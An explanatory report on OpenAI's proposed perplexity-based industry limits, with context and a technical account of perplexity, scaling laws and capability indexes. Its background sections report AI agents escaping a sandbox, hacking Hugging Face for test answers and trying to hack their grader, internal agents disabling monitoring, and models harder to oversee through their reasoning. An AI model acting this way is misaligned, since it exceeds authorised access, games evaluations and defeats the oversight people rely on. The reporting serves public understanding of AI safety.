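# OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for shared AI limits based on perplexity

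## The proposal and the situation in which it was made

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and is one of the few companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day. Pachocki disclosed the perplexity of successive OpenAI models, a measure of how well they predict text (lower is better), and proposed that AI developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a stated milestone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea in a post on X the same day and called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*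 (2026).

Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be set or when it should take effect, as Stanciuc noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). OpenAI did report that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that its latest models score below 0.8.

Pachocki worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models. In the September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*, he recalled the night in mid-2023 when the first convincing results came in. He spent it at the office, wondering how to alert people to what the results meant.

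### How developers train a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model goes through a very large body of data, mostly text, and at each position assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually comes next would have received a slightly higher probability. Pretraining consists of repeating this step on an enormous amount of computing hardware. Given the words "The capital of France is", a model early in training spreads its probability over thousands of tokens, while a well-trained one puts most of it on "Paris". Pachocki wrote that AI is "grown more than designed" because engineers choose the data and the procedure but don't write the resulting skills into the model.

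Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may well respond with five more questions if pages of that sort tend to go on that way. Post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, turns the base model into something people can use. Pachocki regards most post-training methods as ways of harnessing an intelligence that pretraining has already produced, so his measure applies to the base model and not to the finished product. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point at the top of his commentary, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

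Much of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a simple program that checks the answer to a maths problem, or another AI model that judges whether a reply fits a written description of how the model should behave. Using the second kind of grader is one of the main ways developers work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards.

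Reinforcement learning also taught models to reason at length. A reasoning model writes out its working in words, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers can reward only the final answer, over many problems, and the model learns which ways of reasoning lead to right answers. OpenAI has tried not to grade the chain of thought itself. As Pachocki explains, a model that is not rewarded for presentable reasoning has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there, so overseers who read the chain of thought have some hope of catching them.

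Two terms about the speed of AI development recur in the debate. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems improve AI systems, so that each advance can speed up the next. Pacing means slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. It is a weaker demand than a pause, because training continues.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on experimental models. The models worked as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction, inside a sandbox, an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. The models escaped, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports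 that OpenAI announced this on 21 July as an "unprecedented cyber incident". California later said in court that about 700 agents took part in the intrusion and that it lasted roughly two and a half days, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026).

The direct damage was small. Hugging Face said that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, and its investigation indicated that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI acknowledged in a report of 26 August that the agents had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. People in the industry were alarmed because nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face.

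Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival and the maker of the Claude models, had also reported four such cases by the end of September. In each, a model reached the internet from a test environment and entered someone else's systems without authorisation. Meta had disclosed a testing incident too, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

### The calls to slow down

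Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* on 6 September. He wrote that internal results made him strongly expect that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, and that he was concerned no one was prepared for it. His central worry is generalisation. Developers can train a model to behave well in the situations they think of, but a more capable model encounters situations increasingly unlike those, and there is no satisfactory theory of how it will act in them. Hugging Face was one of his examples. The agents had followed a rule against social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), but did other things that were outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

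Without a theory, developers have to watch what their models do. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the chain of thought, and Pachocki reported that the company could rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it less clear where the ungraded reasoning begins and ends. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Improved pretraining adds to the problem because it makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning down. This point connects the September essay to the November one, since perplexity is a measure of progress in pretraining.

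On OpenAI's behalf, Pachocki promised to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", where scaling means training with more computing power. He did not say what would count as a need. He also wanted the industry's existing voluntary safety policies to become mandatory standards for continued development that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Until then, he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common, and he called on governments to make international coordination on AI a top priority.

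Pachocki did not call for a stop, and he thought the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was defence, because the world will need capable, aligned AI to secure its infrastructure against other AI. He also wrote that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier, although he did not think greatly speeding up the field was the right collective choice. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, praised the warning but objected to this focus. Pachocki had mentioned that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but gives priority to self-improvement and automated alignment research. Mowshowitz would prefer the reverse, and blames competitive pressure for the choice.

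About a week later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He linked to Pachocki's essay as evidence that this was happening outside Anthropic too. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which, by his account, the agents behaved like a devoted collective, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the grader that scored them. He feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

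He also addressed what anyone would do with the extra time. When people called for a pause in 2023, he wrote, the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, and studying them for that purpose would have been like doing human psychology on bacteria. Current models show deception and cheating, so a delay of a year or two would now allow useful research.

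Amodei set out a plan in three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and can report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for others.
- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some forms of this are legally difficult and would need government support.
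- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as that is possible and compliance can be verified.

Pachocki's common limits would be a form of coordination between companies. In the November essay, Pachocki writes that "shared" safety measures are urgent, and acknowledges the connection to Amodei's essay by linking to it from that word.

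Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, responded favourably to Amodei, as Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning that race, and questioned whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

### The White House accord

For the time being the American government left the industry to do just that. On 29 September Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general. The signed document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding"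 accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes it at some length. Besides Trump, the signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and, for OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman.

The companies committed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems found. These commitments do not limit how capable a model may become, but the companies also agreed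 to meet regularly to develop updated safety standards as capabilities advance, and they could consider a proposal like Pachocki's at those meetings.

The accord has little force. The White House announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called the commitments voluntary when he presented them, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Trump called them "morally binding". The text allows that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time, but earlier the same day Trump had promised that the government would not limit the development of AI. The United States and China had agreed the week before on a channel for handling AI incidents, and Trump made it clear that he did not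 want to cooperate much beyond that, because America was ahead. Both remarks appear in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, and they leave little room for the international coordination that Pachocki had asked for three weeks before.

On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day, Altman said on television that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

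### California's lawsuit

On 16 November Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. The state called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). Xinhua reports that Bonta also alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times, but had told the public of only 27 cases.

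The suit is based on California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a whole community shares. According to Xinhua, Bonta wants court orders making OpenAI change its practices, restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. OpenAI disputes the allegations. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the state was singling out one company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July.

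Some of Bonta's material comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. In October the company reported that agents it was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Pachocki's essay, under which going past a limit depends on progress in monitoring, appeared six days after the suit. Pachocki does not present it as a reply to California. He writes that publishing the figures took some consideration, because they show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. In September he had asked for shared safety bars without naming a quantity for setting them, and he now proposes perplexity.

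## What perplexity measures and how it differs from a capability score

To measure perplexity, a tester takes held-out data, meaning text that the developer kept out of training, and runs the model through it token by token. At each position the tester looks up p, the probability that the model gave to the token that really does come next, and ignores the probabilities of all the others. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the n tokens of the text, and perplexity is its exponential:

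log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

The text has to be new to the model because a model can memorise its training data and score well on it without being able to predict other text. Researchers also call log-perplexity "cross-entropy loss" or "pretraining loss", since it is the quantity that pretraining reduces.

Suppose the text reads "They walked to the edge of the pine forest" and the tester scores only the last four words, counting each as one token. With made-up probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

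| Token | p | −ln p | −log₂ p (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| of | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.152 |
| the | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.000 |
| pine | 0.2 | 1.609 | 2.322 |
| forest | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.737 |

The values of −ln p add up to 2.92. Dividing by four gives a log-perplexity of about 0.73, and e to that power gives a perplexity of about 2.07. A model that gave two tokens a probability of one half each at every step would have a perplexity of exactly 2, so the model in the example was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Its uncertainty varied a lot around that average, since it gave "of" a probability close to 1 and "pine" a probability of one fifth.

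Perplexity cannot be lower than 1, the score of a model that gives every correct token a probability of 100%. OpenAI's figures, about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for its latest models, are therefore log-perplexities. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7 and below about 2.2. OpenAI measured its base models on a fixed held-out dataset from its own codebase, as Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation organisation METR. The figures also depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

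### Confidence and correctness

Log-perplexity depends on how much probability a model gave to the actual tokens, not on how many answers it got right. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the sum, and one at 0.1% adds 6.9, so confident mistakes raise log-perplexity a lot. On a test of yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 80% of the time and always puts 99% on its choice has a log-perplexity of 0.93. A model that is right only 70% of the time but always puts 60% on its choice has a log-perplexity of 0.63. Lower is better, so the less accurate model gets the better score.

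*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a model becomes more confident, its accuracy has to rise enough to justify the confidence, or its perplexity gets worse. The paper also proves that, for a wide class of language models, a model that can copy some very long string with high confidence must fail to copy another string on which its log-perplexity is nearly as good. In one test, the two strings were a row of 0s and the same row ending in a 1. As the rows grew longer, the model became less likely to copy the final 1, but this single error was averaged over so many easy tokens that it hardly changed the perplexity.

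Copying bits is an artificial task, but perplexity averages over tokens in the same way on ordinary text, where one wrong token can ruin a long proof or program. The confidence problem matters less on text that resembles the training data, because pretraining pushes a model's confidence towards how often it is right. Veličković and colleagues found that perplexity mostly picked the wrong model when the test data differed from the training data.

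### Why prediction is compression

Pachocki describes pretraining as training a "compressor" and treats the word as equivalent to "predictor", citing a 1948 theorem by Claude Shannon. The connection is easiest to see in arithmetic coding, which uses a model's predictions to compress a file.

The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. In the example above, "of" gets a piece of width 0.9. The encoder keeps that piece and divides it again among the possible second tokens, and so on. After "forest", the remaining piece has a width of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.054. Any number inside this piece identifies the whole phrase, and writing one in binary takes about −log₂ 0.054 ≈ 4.2 bits, plus one or two for rounding. Anyone with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the words. The phrase would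 take 144 bits if stored as plain characters at eight bits each.

In arithmetic coding, a better prediction leaves a wider piece of the interval, which takes fewer bits to identify. Greene (2026) points out in *Compression and Intelligence* that the pretraining loss is exactly the average number of bits per token (or that number times a constant, if the logarithm is natural). Lowering the loss therefore also shortens the file into which the model could compress the text. On long texts, arithmetic coding comes within a couple of bits of the theoretical minimum for the model.

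This accounting leaves out the size of the model, which the recipient must already have. The Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a billion bytes of English Wikipedia, includes the size of the program and any neural network it uses. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, reports that the winning entry at the time shrank the file by a factor of 8.9, compared with about 3 for an ordinary zip program. A frontier model would do badly in that contest because its file is far larger than the text. Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts, regardless of its size.

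### The floor under the loss

Shannon's theorem also sets a limit. Every source of text has an entropy, which is the average number of bits per token that someone would need if they knew the true probability of every continuation. No method of compression can do better than this on average. A model whose probabilities differ from the true ones pays a penalty, so that

log-perplexity = entropy + penalty for wrong probabilities

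with both terms in the same units. Training can reduce the penalty to zero at best. The entropy remains, because a writer might have walked to the edge of the pine forest or of the frozen lake, and nothing earlier in the text settles which.

Researchers can estimate the entropy of English but not calculate it. In 1951 Shannon asked people to guess a text letter by letter and inferred an entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Finding a lower bound is especially hard because text that looks random may follow a rule that nobody has noticed. Liu gives the example of a long run of digits from far inside π, which looks random but has zero entropy for anyone who knows where it came from.

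Scaling laws describe how quickly models approach the floor. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that a language model's loss falls as a power of its size, of the amount of training data and of the computing power used. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a law of this kind with an explicit floor:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of training tokens. The researchers estimated the constants A, B, α and β and the floor E by training many models of different sizes. They put E at 1.69 per token but gave no margin of error. Liu converts this estimate to about 0.54 bits per character, a little below Shannon's range.

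When developers divide their computing power sensibly between a larger model and more data, the loss under this law depends only on training compute. Liu gives the law as L = 1.69 + 1070 / C^0.154, where L is the loss and C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in training. Ten times the compute shrinks the gap between the loss and the floor of 1.69 by about 30%, and halving the gap takes about 90 times the compute. The law describes one family of models and one training method, and a developer who finds a better method can reach the same loss with less compute.

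OpenAI's latest figures, below 0.8, do not contradict a floor of 1.69, because the floor depends on the kind of text and the tokenizer. OpenAI tests its models on its own codebase, which Hoffmann's team did not use, and program code is usually much more predictable than prose. The 1.69 figure therefore does not show how close OpenAI's models are to the floor of OpenAI's own test.

Liu's essay illustrates the gap with a hypothetical perfect judge, who reads a stream of text and knows exactly how likely a human and a model would each be to write it. Each token shifts the judge's odds, and the average shift is smaller when the gap is smaller. If the gap halves, the judge has to read twice as much to become equally sure who is writing. Liu estimates a gap of 0.14 for GPT-4, at which the judge would reach odds of ten to one after about 16 tokens, though real judges would need much more text.

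The scaling laws made loss useful for planning, since developers could train small models and use them to forecast a large model's loss before paying to train it. Kaplan, first author on the 2020 paper, later co-founded Anthropic and is now its chief science officer. In the company's reply to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he has reservations about using it as a limit.

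Shlegeris's *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* compared people with models at predicting web text, using both first-guess accuracy and perplexity. People did worse on both measures than GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019 that could barely hold a conversation. A developer therefore cannot set a perplexity limit by asking what a human expert would score.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

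Researchers usually measure a model's abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers. A single benchmark is useful for only one to three years before the best models get nearly everything right. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who have answered different questions. In its common form, each pupil has an ability and each question has a difficulty and a steepness, which is how sharply it separates strong pupils from weak ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same formula to whole benchmarks:

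predicted score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is its steepness, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model three units above should score 95%.

A program starts with only the benchmark scores and searches for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce them. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Not every model has to take every test. If an old model and a middle one share an easy benchmark, and the middle one shares a hard benchmark with a new model, the program can place all three on one scale. The program uses no information about release dates or training compute.

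The formula depends only on differences between capability and difficulty, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.2 at 152, with an interval from 149 to 157, so a lead of one or two points means little.

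Reducing ability to one number loses information. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Developers can also train for the benchmarks, which raises a model's score by more than its ability. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares the ECI to IQ, where the statistical model determines what a 15-point step means. It compares log-perplexity to reaction time, which is related to intelligence in people, but not linearly. Equal steps on either scale need not reflect equal gains in what a model can do.

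The most important difference for Pachocki's proposal is that the ECI normally applies to the finished model, including what reinforcement learning has taught it, while his measure does not. Many entries in Epoch's table specify how much reasoning the model was allowed, such as "GPT-5.2 (xhigh)". Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 a year for models that do not reason at length. Two models can therefore score about the same on Pachocki's measure but differently on the ECI. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

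Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI. The company adapted Epoch's code and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to two pages of online notes on its model evaluations, *Epoch AI* and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data. Few scores connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so an AECI score of 150 does not mean the same as an ECI score of 150.

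## OpenAI's published figures from GPT-3.5 to late 2026

Pachocki's essay charts the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, to one that OpenAI had not yet released. All the scores come from the same held-out set of OpenAI's own source code. Private code suits this purpose because it does not circulate on the web, where crawlers collecting training data could pick it up by accident.

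OpenAI has made measurements of this kind for years. Its GPT-4 technical report, from March 2023, used loss on code from the company's internal codebase to check whether small models' results could predict a large model's. According to Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, the team that trained GPT-4.5 insisted on loss and perplexity as its core metrics, ahead of task benchmarks. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) describes the scores as results on the "current main evaluation dataset", which suggests that OpenAI once used a different test set and later retested its old models on this one.

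### The scores

The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 figures in this table are the rounded ones in overfeed.news. The others come from a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Released | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | about 0.99 | about 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | about 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
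| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model | not released (November 2026) | 0.732 | 2.08 |

The last column assumes natural logarithms. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes the numbers on the chart that way.

Dividing 1 by the perplexity gives the probability that a model typically assigned to the correct token (strictly, the geometric mean). This probability was about 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4, 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48% for the unreleased model. The unreleased model could compress the test code into a file about a quarter smaller than GPT-3.5 could, if both models split the code into the same number of tokens.

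Most differences in loss between generations of models look small, as these do. The unreleased model is ahead of Astra by 0.029, about as much as GPT-4.5 gained over GPT-4o.

### Little change until late 2025, then a steep fall

Log-perplexity fell by less than 0.01 in the 25 months between GPT-4 and o3. The flat stretch continued after o3. Mowshowitz sees little difference in the chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

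GPT-4.5 is the exception, and Mowshowitz attributes its better score to its size. OpenAI released o3 seven weeks later, but o3 scored at the same level as GPT-4o. The chart therefore partly reflects how large a model OpenAI chose to build and sell at a given time, not only how good its methods were. Raschka would like to see the scores plotted against training compute, which would help separate the two.

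In Mowshowitz's reading, the scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so the first part of the 2026 drop only returned scores to a level OpenAI had already reached with a larger model. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November according to すまほん!!'s *OpenAI、「GPT-6.2 Astra」を突如リリース！6.2 Solは低コストなのにClaude Fable 5.2に迫る超コスパに？* (2026), scored far below both.

Simple subtraction gives a rough rate for each period. The calculation below puts GPT-5.2 at 0.90, close to o3.

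| Period | Fall in log-perplexity | Months | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 0.08 | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4 to o3 | 0.008 | 25 | 0.004 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 | 0.09 | 36 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.14 | 11 | 0.15 |

The rate from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is too high when calculated from release dates, because the two releases were unusually close together. OpenAI finished training GPT-3.5 in early 2022 and GPT-4 that August. Between those dates, the loss fell at roughly 0.16 a year, about the same pace as in 2026. So OpenAI's models have improved this fast before, although only from one model to the next and when the models were much weaker.

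### METR's estimate

Two days after Pachocki's essay, Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham published METR's analysis of the figures. They plotted log-perplexity against release date and fitted two connected straight lines, using a program to find the slopes and meeting point that brought the lines closest to the data. The lines meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year before the breakpoint and about 14% a year after it.

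METR showed the unreleased model on its chart but sensibly left it out of the fit, because the model has no release date and OpenAI could only plot it by its evaluation date. Companies usually release a model some time after pretraining it, so including one that had not been through this delay would have made the slope too steep. At the 2026 rate, the unreleased model's lead over Astra equals about ten weeks of progress.

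The factor of seven is uncertain. METR puts it at roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Most of the uncertainty comes from the earlier period, when the loss changed so little that one or two models determine the slope. Starting from GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 gives the 0.004 a year in the table above, which would suggest that progress became almost forty times faster. Using only record lows, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and then to Astra, gives a factor of about four.

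METR's fit and the simple subtraction both give a rate of about 0.15 a year for 2026, so the rate is a better number to quote than the multiple.

### Whether the shape is an artefact

Toby Ord, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, raised the concern on X that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. Several features of the measurement could have distorted the curve, though not all in the same direction.

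OpenAI switched from a tokenizer with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens (cl100k) for GPT-4 to one with about 200,000 (o200k) for GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary contains longer tokens, so the same code is usually split into fewer of them. Since log-perplexity is an average per token, it rises when there are fewer tokens, even if the model predicts the code just as well.

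If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's test code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to about 0.86 on the old tokenizer, and its improvement over GPT-4 would be 0.05 instead of 0.006. Based on the endpoints in the table above, progress in 2026 would then be about three times as fast as before, instead of five.

This switch happened in 2024, so it can't have caused the fall in 2026. A second switch could have caused it only if the newer tokenizer cut the same code into about 18% more tokens. That would be an odd choice for OpenAI, because more tokens make a model slower and more expensive to run.

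OpenAI's test set was small, so each model's average loss is noisy. If the set had 100,000 tokens, and the values of −ln p had a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of a model's score would be about 0.006. The true error would be somewhat larger, because tokens in the same file are not independent. OpenAI tested every model on the same code, which makes comparisons between models more precise than the individual scores, since a difficult file raises every model's loss. The difference of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 may still be sampling noise, but the fall of 0.14 in 2026 is much too large to be.

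A small set can also be unrepresentative, and more precise measurement would not fix that. One company's code has its own naming habits, internal libraries and house style. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on other parts of the same codebase, the models would have learned these patterns and would predict the held-out files better without being better at anything else.

The age of the code could matter for a similar reason. Models trained before a software library existed will be bad at predicting code that uses it, so a recently collected test set puts old models at a disadvantage. But GPT-5.2 learned from data several years newer than GPT-4's and scored about the same, which suggests that newer training data alone did not help much.

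**More code in training.** Raschka suggests that some of the gains in pretraining may come from "fairly boring work", such as figuring out how much code to put in the training mix. A model trained on a larger share of code will usually predict code better, perhaps at the expense of other text. If OpenAI did this, its scores would be accurate, but a chart based only on code would overstate the models' general improvement.

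I take this more seriously than the tokenizer or the sampling error, because developers had an obvious commercial reason to train for programming in 2026. OpenAI could settle it by publishing the same models' loss on web text, books and mathematics. For now the nearest evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares the perplexity of such models with their ECI scores, and the results were similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture of pretraining data. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't tell us how OpenAI changed its own training data.

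The chart places released models by release date. If OpenAI now releases models sooner after pretraining than it used to, the fall will look steeper than the underlying progress. For example, if Astra's delay was six months shorter than GPT-5.2's, the two models' pretraining was 17 months apart instead of 11, and the rate drops from 0.15 to about 0.10 a year. That is still more than three times the average from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2.

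The best evidence that the faster fall in OpenAI's loss isn't purely an artefact comes from Anthropic, which published its own loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll's summary of an update METR then made to its analysis, Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Anthropic used different test data, so a quirk of OpenAI's codebase can't explain both curves, but a change that both companies made, such as training on more code, could.

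Together, these problems make the size of the acceleration doubtful, but I don't think they make it likely that the acceleration is an illusion. None of them alone is large enough to produce the fall in 2026, except perhaps a big change in the training data, and in that case the fall would reflect a real improvement at predicting code.

### No matching change in the ECI

If OpenAI's base models began to improve several times faster in February 2026, one might expect its finished models to do the same. Techkoll reports that METR checked the Epoch Capabilities Index and its own METR Capability Index (MCI) and found no break in either at the corresponding time. METR had some reason to expect one, since it thinks log-perplexity is probably related to at least some aspects of intelligence.

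The ECI's steady rise in 2026 doesn't show that pretraining stopped improving, though a sceptic could cite the missing break as support for Ord's concern. From o1 to GPT-5.2, the ECI rose by about nine points, by Epoch AI's figures, while the loss barely moved. If the ECI could rise for a year without any help from pretraining, its trend alone isn't enough to tell whether pretraining improved in 2026.

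Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a research note on 5 December. They think models differ in how much they gain from writing more output tokens before they finish a task. Improving a model's skill at using extra tokens can raise its benchmark scores even when the base model hardly changes. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so their scores depend on this skill as well as the quality of the base model. The balance between the two has varied among OpenAI's models over time.

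On this account, OpenAI could have made most of its progress in 2024 and 2025 by teaching models to make good use of long outputs, and more of it in 2026 by improving the base model. The indexes would have risen steadily while log-perplexity stayed flat and then dropped. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* partly fits this account because it advertises better results on demanding tasks "with fewer output tokens", but post-training can also achieve that.

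The METR note's explanation is a hypothesis. METR reviews its notes less thoroughly than its research reports and says they may not represent the whole organisation's views. But researchers could test the hypothesis by giving every OpenAI model since GPT-4 the same benchmarks with the same small limit on output tokens. If it is right, the scores should rise slowly until the end of 2025 and then much faster.

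## Whether lower perplexity means greater intelligence

Pachocki's proposal depends on a theory about where the intelligence of AI models comes from:

1. New general capabilities come mainly from pretraining, in which the model becomes a better compressor.
2. Later methods, such as prompting and reinforcement learning, draw out capabilities that the base model already has.
3. Perplexity on held-out data measures how good the compressor is.
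4. If perplexity keeps falling, more general capabilities will therefore appear, including some that nobody can name in advance.

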